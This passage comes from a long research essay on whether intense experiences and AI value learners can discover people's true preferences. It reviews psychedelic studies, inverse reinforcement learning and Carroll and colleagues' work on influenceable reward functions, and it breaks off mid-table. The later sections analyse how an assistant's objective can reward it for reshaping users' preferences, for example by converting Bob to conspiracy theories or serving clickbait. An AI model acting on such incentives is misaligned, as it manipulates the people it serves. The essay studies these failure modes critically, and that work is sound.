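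*Survey of subjective "God encounter experiences"* (Griffiths, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2019) similarly compared 809 people who felt they had met God without drugs with 3,476 who felt they had done so on a psychedelic. Sweeney and colleagues report that between 67% and 77% of people in each drug group said they had become less afraid of death. But this survey also selected people by how they interpreted their experience.

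Otherwise different experiences may well all reduce people's fear of death. Sweeney and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a virtual out-of-body experience reduced this fear. But the surveys don't report how widely people's attitudes varied before and after, so they can't show that attitudes converged. Even if attitudes did converge, that wouldn't show that people had discovered something, because feeling certain of an afterlife could comfort many people whether or not there is one.

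### The same drug in different company

The expectations, mood and intentions that people bring to a drug experience (the "set") vary greatly, and so do the surroundings, including the company and the wider culture (the "setting"). *Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry* (2021) describes young Americans in the 1960s who took psychedelics to free themselves from their society, and young Huichol people in Mexico who ate peyote, a cactus containing mescaline, to become full members of theirs. Some of those Americans said the drugs gave them a sense of universal love, but anthropologists have described Amazonian societies that used psychedelics to prepare for violent conflict with other groups.

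Ido Hartogsohn argues that psychedelics make things seem more meaningful. In *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, Pace and Devenot (2021) use this idea to explain why the drugs don't seem to push users toward any particular politics. If a drug adds meaning to whatever someone is thinking about or surrounded by, it might strengthen a pacifist's beliefs at a peace festival and a fascist's beliefs at a fascist meeting.

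Their examples include The Base, a neo-Nazi group whose members took LSD together in a ritual that involved beheading a stolen ram. They also cite the investigative outlet Bellingcat, which studied 75 neo-Nazis' online accounts of how they became radicals. Four said an LSD experience had been important. One of them had watched documentaries about Hitler with his father as a child, and continued to watch them while taking LSD.

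Such cases disprove the idea that psychedelics make everyone tolerant, but they don't show how often the drugs make people less tolerant. Most users could still become a little more tolerant while a few became fascists. In an earlier survey of 893 drug users, those who had taken psychedelics were less authoritarian than those who had taken only cocaine or alcohol, which suggests that psychedelics increase tolerance on average. Pace and Devenot object that the drug may not be the reason for the difference, because someone who would travel to an Indigenous community to drink ayahuasca is probably open to other cultures already.

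In *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by questioning people before and after they took a psychedelic. In three studies, participants rated their agreement with five statements, such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority", on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating didn't change significantly in any study. The paper also gives the standard deviations, so readers can check whether the ratings moved closer together.

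| Group | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|
| People who planned to take a psychedelic anyway | 0.61 | 0.55 after two weeks, 0.60 after four |
| Healthy volunteers given 25 mg of psilocybin | 0.58 | 0.62 after two weeks, 0.62 after four |
| Patients with depression given psilocybin | 0.86 | 0.76 at six weeks |
| Patients with depression given escitalopram, an antidepressant | 0.69 | 0.70 at six weeks |

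The results show no clear convergence. The spread fell most among the patients who took psilocybin, but there were only 30 of them, and a fall of that size could easily be due to chance. In the first group, only 269 of the original 629 people answered after two weeks and 180 after four, so changes in who answered could have affected the spread.

The figures don't clearly support Pace and Devenot either. If psychedelics strengthened people's existing politics, one would expect the more and less authoritarian participants to move apart. But these studies were a poor test of this, because nearly everyone started out fairly anti-authoritarian, with averages around 2, and the researchers didn't record the political surroundings in which people took the drugs.

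People can also agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. Several studies link psychedelic use with feeling connected to nature. Many people would associate that feeling with progressive politics, but Pace and Devenot quote Ernst Lehmann, a Nazi professor of botany, who called the striving for connectedness with nature the true essence of National Socialist thought. Lehmann and a modern environmentalist might both have given "I feel part of nature" the highest score on a questionnaire.

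### Israelis and Palestinians drinking ayahuasca together

Setting is harder to ignore when participants come from opposing sides of a conflict. *Relational Processes in Ayahuasca Groups of Palestinians and Israelis* (Roseman, Ron and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 18 Jewish Israelis and 13 Palestinians who had taken part in mixed ayahuasca ceremonies. Most had come for personal or spiritual growth, and no ceremony's main stated purpose was peacemaking.

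Eighteen of the 31 participants described moments when everyone seemed united and national or religious identities fell away. One Palestinian man from the West Bank said that people stopped seeing one another as Israeli or Palestinian. Stace's view would predict such experiences. But more of them, 21, described feeling connected through their differences, often when somebody sang or prayed in Arabic or Hebrew. Some Jewish participants said that hearing Arabic had frightened them at first and later moved them to tears.

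Fifteen people described visions or strong emotions about the conflict itself. A former Israeli soldier saw himself arresting a man at home, then saw the same arrest from the family's perspective. He was horrified by the masked soldier at the door and hated himself for what he had done. Later he began to learn Arabic. He already knew he had carried out arrests, but the drug may have helped him imagine what they had been like for the families. A family who had lived through such a raid could tell him whether he imagined it correctly, which the vision alone can't show.

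The visions didn't always make the group more harmonious. *On Revelations and Revolutions* (Roseman and Karkabi, 2021) describes a Palestinian citizen of Israel, Ruqaiya, who had denied her national identity. On Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement, she had a vision of war and of blood flowing into the land. She sang the opening verses of the Quran to the group, meaning to tell the Jewish participants that fasting was not enough to atone for what had happened to her people. Some rejected the message. Ruqaiya went on to lead ceremonies that included Palestinian culture and political awareness.

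Organisers had tried to keep politics out, and Roseman and Karkabi occasionally heard people say that "mysticism unifies, while politics divide". They argue that this kind of unity suited the Israeli majority. In most ceremonies, Palestinians made up no more than a fifth of participants, and the main language was Hebrew. If the Palestinians kept quiet about the occupation for the sake of harmony, the group would seem to agree more than it did. Ruqaiya's song made the disagreement more obvious but may also have given the others a more accurate idea of what she valued.

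Both papers draw on the same interviews, and neither measured the participants' values before their first ceremony. Most of the interviewees had drunk ayahuasca many times. Someone who came once, disliked sitting with the other side and never returned would have been less likely to be interviewed. The interviews show that people can come to sympathise with their opponents at these ceremonies, but they can't show how common this is or whether the participants' political views became more alike.

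### Rabbis, ministers and a priest

A trial with clergy seems a good way to test whether psychedelics draw people of different faiths together. Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues (2025) gave psilocybin to religious leaders who had never taken a psychedelic (*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*). According to Religion News Service, the participants included five rabbis, a Catholic priest, several Protestant ministers and a Muslim leader.

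The researchers assigned 13 people to receive psilocybin early and 16 to wait. Six months after screening, those who had taken it reported more positive changes in their religious practices, their attitudes to their religion and their effectiveness as religious leaders. Twenty-four people completed both sessions. Sixteen months after the second session, 96% of them rated at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 79% strongly agreed that the experiences had improved practices such as prayer or meditation.

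Suppose that after the sessions a rabbi finds more meaning in the Torah and a minister preaches about Christ with more conviction. Both would report a positive change, but they might disagree about God at least as much as before. This result would be consistent with both Katz's view and Stace's. To test for convergence, the researchers would need to ask the clergy before and after the sessions about beliefs and values on which their religions differ, and compare how widely the answers varied each time.

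People's backgrounds may have mattered too. Volunteers in Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues' London psilocybin trial reported searching more for meaning, but almost no change in how religious they were. For the clergy, religion was an obvious place to find meaning. The two trials used different questions, though, so they can't be compared closely.

The sample was also small and unusual. The religion scholar Gary Laderman told Presbyterian Outlook that he didn't know what anyone could generalise from about 25 people who were "mostly self-selected liberal Christians". The participants rated themselves, and they knew whether they had already taken psilocybin.

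There were also problems with how the researchers ran the trial. An audit by the Johns Hopkins ethics board found that two unapproved people had worked directly on the study there, including one of its funders. Another funder, whose role the team hadn't disclosed to the board, led the analysis of what participants said. The journalist Michael Pollan reports that one funder interviewed participants and another helped to run sessions. One of the funding bodies grew out of an organisation that aims to make direct experience of the sacred available to more people. People who hoped for reports like the clergy's were closely involved in collecting and interpreting them, though this doesn't show that the reports were false.

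### Closer to some people and further from others

Sharing a powerful experience can also bind people to one another. The fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Khaldun, whom Roseman and colleagues discuss, thought that rituals preserve the solidarity of small groups. More recently, the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues have studied the bonds formed by shared ordeals such as war and painful initiations. In a survey of Libyan rebels, they found that front-line fighters were more likely than rebels in support roles to feel more strongly bound to their battalion than to their families.

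Someone in this position may be willing to die for people he met a year ago. He may also adopt their views, because he trusts them or because disagreeing would feel like a betrayal. That could bring values together within groups and push them apart between groups. Suppose Ann and Ben go through an ordeal with one group, and Carla and Dev with another. Afterwards Ann and Ben both rate worldly success at 2, and Carla and Dev both rate it at 8. A researcher who visited only one group would report perfect convergence, but the standard deviation for all four people has risen from 2.2 to 3.

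The effect is less clear when the group includes people from both sides of a conflict. Roseman and colleagues describe "communitas", the anthropologists Victor and Edith Turner's term for a temporary state in which differences of rank stop mattering and people meet as fellow human beings. Such moments may help an Israeli and a Palestinian trust each other, but they can also provide enough relief from an unequal relationship to make it easier to return to. In that case, the participants would leave with warm feelings but still have their old disagreements.

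### What would count as a discovery

To test whether an experience brings people's values together by revealing what they already wanted, researchers could start with people who disagree. They would ask about specific choices, such as how much pay someone would give up for a day off each week, because nearly everyone agrees with general statements such as "family matters". They would then randomly assign people to four groups. Three would go through the experience, and these might have a Buddhist teacher, a business coach and no teacher, respectively. The fourth would stay at home. Everyone would answer the same questions again in private before discussing the experience, and once more a year later.

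If each group converged on a different answer, the cause would probably be the teachers or the other participants. A shared cue would be a less likely explanation if people in all three settings moved towards the same answer, including some who had expected the opposite. The distinction matters for proposals such as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which rely on people's wishes coming to agree.

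But agreement across settings wouldn't prove that the preference was there before the experience, since a drug might make everyone care less about money, much as heroin gives very different people the same craving. The researchers would also need evidence from before the experience. Suppose Dev comes back caring less about success than he did, and Ann, who went with a different group, comes back caring more. Dev's old diaries show that his promotions pleased him less than he expected, while Ann's show that she was proudest in the years when her work went well. If most people's diaries fit their new answers in this way, the researchers would have good reason to think the experience had helped people see something true about themselves. The experience would more likely have changed what people valued if their diaries gave no hint of the new answers.

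## Inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning them

A machine that is supposed to act on people's values usually has only a record of what they did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use such a record to look for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

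People make mistakes, so most IRL methods treat a person as "noisily optimal". She knows what each option is worth to her and usually picks the best one, but sometimes slips. A common version is the Boltzmann rule:

probability of choosing a ∝ exp(β × R(a))

Here R(a) is the value of option a to her, and β measures how reliably she picks better options over worse ones. She chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is very large.

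A longer record averages out random slips, but not the effects of a person's ignorance of their own preferences. From Ruth's twenty years of weekends with friends, an IRL program would infer that she much prefers company, even if she had never found out how much she likes being alone. More such weekends would only strengthen that inference.

### Mistaken about the world, or about oneself

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tackled part of this problem. They wrote a program that calculates how likely many combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses are, given what a person did. In one example, the program allows two explanations for why someone takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her or, if a nearby noodle shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles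 without knowing it was closed.

In another example, a person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. A standard program infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program allows for people who plan to eat at the café but give in when they get close to the doughnuts, and it calculates a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café. The researchers showed similar journeys to 120 people, who also favoured explanations involving temptation.

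The people in these examples know their own tastes but are wrong about which shops are open or how they will behave when they smell doughnuts. Ruth did not know whether she would enjoy the thing itself, and she could find out only by trying it.

### Helping someone who is still trying things

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of ignorance. A multi-armed bandit is a problem, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs she doesn't know. In the paper's version, she asks a robot for an option each round, the robot carries out that option or another one, and she experiences the payoff. The robot sees what she asks for but not how much she enjoys the result.

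If Ruth already knows what she likes and only slips now and then, the robot can carry out whichever request she has made most often. It will make a limited number of mistakes and then serve her well indefinitely. The same policy can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose an evening out is reliably worth 60 to her, while an evening alone is worth 70 on average but varies. A burst pipe ruins her first evening alone, and she rates it 20. From then on she asks to go out, because she expects an evening alone to be worse, and the robot always obliges. She could have got stuck like this without a robot, but this robot will never get her to try another evening alone.

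Chan and colleagues prove that a different robot can eventually get her the best option nearly all the time, if she most often asks for whatever has gone best on average so far. This robot occasionally makes her try each option, less often as time passes, and otherwise carries out her most frequent request.

They also simulated people choosing among four options over 50 rounds, with each choice paying 1 or 0. One simulated person chose at random a tenth of the time and otherwise took the option that had done best so far. A robot trained to help this kind of learner raised her total by 2.13, while one that assumed she already knew her tastes lowered it by 3.95. For three of the five kinds of learner they tested, an observer that made the same assumption had worse estimates of the payoffs after watching five choices than before watching any.

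Being good at learning didn't necessarily make someone easy to help. One simulated person stayed with an option if it had just given a reward and switched at random if it hadn't. This strategy does poorly without help because she abandons good options after a single disappointment. But the robot could infer from each request exactly how the last round had gone, so it could do the learning for her. Together they earned only 3.5 less than they would have by always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 less for the best unassisted strategy.

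All of these learners were short computer programs. A robot trained to help one kind often harmed another, and nobody knows which kind Ruth resembles.

Other researchers have tried to use the learning itself as evidence. If someone goes to parties less often after each one she attends, we can learn something from the trend that we couldn't learn from the total. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who sees each version of a learner's strategy and looks for a reward function that explains the changes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer needs to see only the learner's actions, but must already know her learning rule and how fast she learns, and we rarely know either about a person.

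### What an observer can hope to learn

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer with weaker assumptions. A learner chooses repeatedly and sees how good each choice was. The observer sees only her choices and must estimate the reward function after each one. The paper considers two kinds of learner.

A *no-regret learner* may learn in any way, as long as her losses grow slowly enough. Her regret after T choices is what she would have earned by taking the best option every time, minus what she did earn:

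regret = T × R\*(best option) − [R\*(a₁) + R\*(a₂) + … + R\*(a_T)]

R\* is her true reward function, scaled here from 0 to 1, and a₁ to a_T are her choices. She is a no-regret learner if her regret stays below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. For example, if f(T) is the square root of T, she loses at most 10 over 100 choices, or 0.1 per choice, and at most 100 over 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice.

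A *Boltzmann learner* follows the Boltzmann rule but uses her current estimates of the values instead of the true ones. Her estimates approach the truth over time, in the sense that if we add up her largest error about any option at each step, the total also grows more slowly than T.

The researchers measure the observer's errors in three ways. The most lenient measure, the *best-response distance*, is how much the learner would lose by taking the option the observer thinks is best. A stricter one, the *KL divergence*, compares how often a person following the Boltzmann rule would choose each option under the observer's values and under the true ones. The strictest is the largest error in the value of any option. For each measure, they add up the errors over time and ask whether the average must shrink towards zero.

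| What the observer tries to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Can be guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often she would choose each option | Cannot be guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The value of every option | Cannot be guaranteed | Can be guaranteed once she has tried everything |

The conjectures are about how fast particular errors shrink. An observer that knows every value to within 0.03 can lose at most 0.06 by picking the option it thinks is best, so the result about values also gives some assurance about the best option.

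The observer can find a no-regret learner's best option with a simple method. It guesses anything at first, then guesses whatever she chose last time. The first guess loses at most 1, because values run from 0 to 1, and each later guess loses exactly what her previous choice lost. The observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T). If her best option depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining, the observer copies her last choice in that situation, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

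### Three ways to spend a Friday

Suppose Ruth can spend Friday evenings alone, at a choir rehearsal, or at a party. The observer doesn't know which row of this table describes her.

| | Alone | Choir | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir is a close second | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Choir is a distant second | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

She tries an evening alone in the first week, choir in the second and a party in the third. Then she stays in every Friday for two years. Her total regret is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 if choir is a close second, and 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 if it is a distant second. Neither total grows after the third week, so she is a no-regret learner in both cases.

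An observer that starts by guessing "party" and then copies her loses 1.25 in total if choir is a close second and 1.70 if it is a distant one. Both losses are within the limit of 1 plus her regret. From the fifth week on, the observer is right every time.

But the program can't infer how much she likes choir, because she behaves identically in both cases. The two possible values, 0.65 and 0.20, are 0.45 apart, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 0.225 in one of the cases. Over 100 weeks these errors add up to at least 22.5, and over 200 weeks to at least 45. Neither watching her for longer nor using a better program would help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof uses the same idea with a learner who always takes the same option, which could be either the only good one or no better than the rest.

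This ignorance does no harm while Ruth can stay in on Fridays. But if builders take over her flat for a month, an assistant that knows only her favourite option can't tell whether to remind her about choir or look for something else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly argue that identifying the best action may not be very useful in practice, because one may want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a new environment.

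### Someone who keeps choosing second best

Now suppose Ruth is a Boltzmann learner with a β of 5 and has learned her tastes well. If choir is a close second, she spends about 55% of Fridays alone, 43% at choir and 3% at parties. If it is a distant second, the shares are about 88%, 7% and 4%. The observer can now tell the two cases apart by counting how often she chooses each option.

It can also work backwards to the values. The Boltzmann rule implies that the gap in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, divided by β. In the first case that gives ln(55/43) ÷ 5, or about 0.05. In the second it gives ln(88/7) ÷ 5, or about 0.51, which is close to the true 0.50. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this the averaging strategy, because the observer uses the share of all past choices that went to each option:

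R(a) = (1/β) × [log share of a − average log share] + constant

The constant is there because adding the same amount to every value wouldn't change what anyone chooses. The observer can learn only the gaps.

They prove that this strategy works, and divide its error into two parts. One arises because the observer has seen too few choices to know what the learner currently thinks, and the other because the learner is still wrong about her own preferences. Both parts shrink with time, but the guarantee weakens sharply if she rarely chooses some option. For Ruth, who goes to a party on 3% of Fridays, I calculate that the proof guarantees estimates within 0.1, with 95% confidence, only after about 800,000 choices, even if she knew her tastes from the start. Such guarantees cover the worst case. In this example, the estimated gap between an evening alone and a party would typically be off by only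 about 0.04 after 1,000 choices, though that many Fridays would still take nearly twenty years.

The observer also has to know β, because the same 55% and 43% would mean a gap of only 0.025 if β were 10. It also has to be right about why Ruth goes to choir. The Boltzmann rule treats each rehearsal as a failure to choose the better evening. If she goes because she likes variety, or because the choir is short of altos, the counts don't measure how much she would enjoy a rehearsal compared with a quiet night in.

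### What the results take for granted

Both kinds of learner have a fixed true reward function and see the exact reward of each choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary by chance, as Ruth's did on the evening of the burst pipe. If her tastes change, there is no longer a single R\* for the observer to find.

They also assume that the learning succeeds. A no-regret learner can ignore an option that is worse than her favourite, but not one that is better. Many players of the fruit game settled into steady choices without trying a fruit that was worth more than bread. If such a fruit keeps appearing, the player's regret grows by the same amount each time she passes it over, so she isn't a no-regret learner. An observer that copied her last choice would repeat her mistake and do about as well as she does.

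The assumption is stronger for a Boltzmann learner, because her estimates have to approach the truth for every option. Someone who has never been on a silent retreat may keep misjudging it for the rest of her life. The averaging strategy also fails for an option she has never chosen, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The proof therefore counts errors only once she has tried every option. That may take a few months if she has three ways to spend a Friday, but she will never try all the jobs, towns and hobbies open to an adult.

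### Who arranges the trials

Della Lena and colleagues show how a provider, such as a shop or a streaming service, can keep a consumer who learns rationally from correcting her mistakes about what she values, even as she keeps consuming. Suppose a guesthouse sells stays that combine hours of silence with hours of guided walks. An hour of either is worth 1 to Ruth, but she thinks an hour of silence is worth 0.9 and an hour of walking 1.2. If a package has two hours of silence and one hour of walking, she expects 2 × 0.9 + 1.2 = 3.0 and gets 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.0. Because she gets the value she expected, she has no reason to revise either estimate, however many of these packages she buys.

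A different package can make her estimate for walks less accurate. She expects 3.9 from three hours of silence and one walk, and gets 4.0. She can't tell which part was better than she expected, so she attributes some of the difference to each. If she had previously tried each once by itself, the model's updating rule improves her estimate for silence, raising it from 0.90 to about 0.93, but it also raises her estimate for walks, which was already too high, from 1.20 to about 1.21.

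Ruth learns fastest, on average, if she tries each thing alone and equally often. If a walk on its own were 0.2 worse than she expected, she would know that the walk was the reason. She would never learn the value of something that the guesthouse stopped offering. Separate trials work in the model because it treats the value of a package as the sum of its parts. If silence is only pleasant after a walk, she also needs to try the two together.

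A provider can slow a consumer's learning without knowing anyone's tastes. It can keep offering the combinations she has already had most often, since she learns little from them. Della Lena and colleagues point out that recommender systems that favour popular items have much the same effect. A provider can speed up her learning by offering together items that rarely appear together in her history, or by offering separately items that usually do appear together.

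In their model, a monopolist gains by preserving consumers' mistake if they overrate a product with a high margin. If they underrate a product that would earn him even more, he gains by helping them discover it. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that Microsoft helped consumers in this way with Office, because people who bought it for Word also came across Excel. Consumers' mistakes can raise the monopolist's profits, but they never raise the total of profits and consumer benefit, and they lower that total if they lead him to sell a worse combination of products. An assistant that earns a commission on retreats would have the same reasons to arrange Ruth's experience so that it preserves her mistakes or corrects them.

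### When to ask and when to suggest a trial

The observer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper can only watch. In the Friday example, an assistant could learn Ruth's preference just by asking what she would do if she couldn't stay in, because she has been to choir and knows how much she likes it.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that people's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they are unsure of the outcome. A doctor who treats every patient with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack, and no others, shows that she thinks missing one is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. Her decisions in obvious cases would not reveal this. Suppose Ruth's sister is staying and there is a 50% chance that she will invite a crowd round on Friday. Staying in is then worth 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40. Ruth should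 go to choir if it is a close second, worth 0.65, and stay in if it is a distant one, worth 0.20, so her choice would help show which it is.

Questions are much less useful when Ruth doesn't know the answer herself. If, before the retreat, she was torn between valuing an evening alone at 70 and at 10, she would have said 40 whichever was true. An assistant could ask her every day for a month and get the same answer. If it treated each answer as new evidence, it would become certain of a number that was wrong either way. They would both learn much more from one good evening alone.

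As in the fruit game, the trial is worthwhile only if she can use what she learns often enough. If an evening out is worth 60, she loses 20 on average by trying one alone and gains 5 on each later evening, so she comes out ahead if she will have more than four later evenings. A trial isn't worth suggesting for a holiday she will take only once, and she can't try out a choice that she can't undo.

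An assistant can often guess from what Ruth has tried whether she knows what she would like. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a user whose judgement of an item is reliable only if she has already consumed similar ones. If Ruth has sung in choirs but never been on a retreat, her opinion of a new choir is useful, but her opinion of a month in a monastery is mostly a guess. The assistant also shouldn't take her refusals at face value, because a user who underrates the best item may keep turning it down and never learn that she would like it.

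One solution is to give people enough experience before ruling anything out. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for a user who is willing to explore and rejects a suggestion only if something else seems clearly better. The system first collects many acceptances, then starts dropping the options she rejects. It needs many suggestions because it observes only whether she accepted each one, not how much she liked it. To cut its chance of picking the wrong favourite from 1% to 0.1%, it needs roughly ten times as many suggestions. If it could observe how much she enjoyed each one, it would need only about one and a half times as many.

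That difference is a good reason to combine a trial with a question. If Ruth has never spent a weekend alone, an assistant could suggest one, preferably at home and without the early nights and the admired teacher, and then ask her how it went. She would then be answering from experience, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess her opinion from whether she booked another. If she declines, the assistant should remember that she turned down something she hadn't tried. If she goes, it can treat her answer as evidence of a taste she already had only if the weekend didn't change that taste.

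## Which changes in preference a value learner should follow

Even if Ruth never spends a weekend alone, she may answer the same question differently next week. An assistant that treated every new answer as a new preference would keep revising its account of her preferences for no good reason. It needs an estimate of how much people's answers vary when nothing special has happened to them.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add and how much they used to drink. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover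 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

### How much answers vary anyway

When people saw the same pair of patients more than once, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Their answers were most consistent when almost everything favoured one patient. They varied more when each patient had several advantages, when people weighed many factors and, to a lesser extent, when people took longer to decide.

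Researchers who ask people once before a retreat and once after it would find even more changes than these figures suggest. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), if her lapses are independent. If 100 people like her went on a retreat that had no effect at all, about 32 of them would answer differently afterward. Without a comparison group, researchers might attribute those changes to the retreat.

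A person can also answer inconsistently without changing how she decides, when two patients seem almost equally deserving to her. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session. They checked how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 new pairs, after allowing for agreement by chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), so some people probably changed how they decided, but the average change over a few days was small.

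The researchers split people at the median on both measures. The 196 people with steadier answers tended to rely more and more on the factor they already found most important. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or tired and taking a shortcut. Another 55 gave unsteady answers but kept weighing many factors in much the same way. The remaining 153 gave unsteady answers and kept changing how much weight they gave each factor. They also decided faster than the 55, so some of them may just have been careless. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why a person changed, and should also ask for reasons.

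The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices it hadn't seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because even a model that predicted a person's usual answers perfectly would be wrong whenever she departed from them. But in three of four tests, errors for the least steady group also increased with the number of questions since training. Random lapses wouldn't cause that increase, so some of the errors probably came from real changes in preference.

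An assistant should average over lapses but follow real changes, and it can't do both with one simple rule. If it averages Ruth's last ten answers, it will take weeks to notice that she has changed, but if it always follows her latest answer, it will act on every lapse. The kidney study covered only a few days of hypothetical choices by people with no medical responsibility, so it provides little evidence about how much people change over years or after an intense experience.

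### Giving the person more than one reward function

The methods in the previous section assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give her several. At each step she is in some "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything that affects her judgement, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The assistant's action can change the outside world, her cognitive state or both. Her rating of an action a that takes the world from s to s′ is

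R_θ(s, a, s′)

A person in one state can also rate what happens to her in another. Ruth may have a firm opinion in March about how an assistant should treat her in April, even if she will disagree with that opinion by then.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He now rates a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. As a believer, he would rate a day without them at −100 and a day with them at 100. No course of action is best by both sets of ratings, so someone has to decide which set the assistant should use.

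Suppose the assistant adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. If it leaves him alone for three days, it gets 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories, it gets −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the next two, for a total of 100. It therefore does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time she clicks.

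They compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays off after three days |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays off after one day |
| The person at the start | If Bob is already a believer, the assistant keeps him one even if he starts to doubt |
| The people she would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help her improve on how she would have developed anyway |
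| The person at each moment, if the assistant leaves her development unchanged | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | The assistant serves clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

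Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of the seventh objective, because it gives authority to an idealised version of people. Carroll and colleagues call the last objective "ParetoUD", for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability.

Counting only the preferences a person starts with can still give an assistant reason to influence her, as an example adapted from Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If only his original ambition counts, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets.

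Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing by spending months changing a user's tastes, but it will choose a misleading headline that gets a click now and loses her trust later. Planning further ahead takes that loss into account, but it also makes slow persuasion worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove that persuasion can pay off in this way for a simple case in which the assistant can change a person once and permanently. If the changed person would give higher average ratings than the assistant could ever get from her unchanged, then changing her is the best policy over a long enough period.

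No formula that uses only the ratings can avoid such problems in every case. Suppose an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want to exercise while she is tired, but she would be glad of it once she had started. Carroll and colleagues give her the same ratings as Bob, so any such formula must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would object to an assistant that converted Bob. They are relying on facts not included in the ratings, such as that exercise is good for her or that conspiracy theories are usually false.

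These examples are deliberately tiny. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people.

### A lawyer considers a retreat

Joan is a tax lawyer who rates her life at 8 out of 10. A three-month retreat would lead her to give up the law for a contemplative life. She rates that life at 4 now, but after the retreat she would rate it at 9.

An assistant that goes by Joan's present ratings shouldn't suggest the retreat, because it would take her from an 8 to a 4. An assistant that goes by the ratings of whichever self exists at the end should suggest it, because she would give a 9 after the retreat and an 8 if she stayed as she is. An assistant that requires both selves to gain shouldn't suggest it, because her present self loses four points. Pettigrew's weighted average would favour the retreat only if her present self had a weight below 0.2.

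Now suppose that the retreat wouldn't change what Joan values. She rates a contemplative life at 4 only because she wrongly imagines endless boredom. If she had an accurate picture of it, she would rate it at 9 today. Under all three rules, the assistant should then suggest the retreat, as long as the rules are applied to her informed rating.

As with Ruth's 40 and 70, we can't tell these two cases apart from the ratings alone. Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't separate them automatically either, because its cognitive states include beliefs. They think designers should generally treat a corrected belief differently from a changed preference, but expect the two to be very hard to separate in practice.

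The assistant may still be able to estimate which case is more likely. Suppose it assigns probability p to Joan's 4 being a mistaken forecast. By her present values, the retreat would then be worth 9p + 4(1 − p) on average. This is more than 8 only if p is above 0.8, so the assistant would need strong evidence that she was mistaken. She may well be mistaken if she has spent every holiday for ten years alone in a cottage with no phone signal. An easier way to find out is for Joan to spend a weekend at the retreat centre and talk to someone who left a similar job to live there. A weekend might correct her forecast and is less likely than three months to change what she wants.

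### Making people easier to please

If only the final rating counts, an assistant can get a higher rating by changing Joan than by improving her life. The table adds two more actions it could take, again with invented ratings.

| What the assistant does | Joan's rating now | Rating by the person she becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 |
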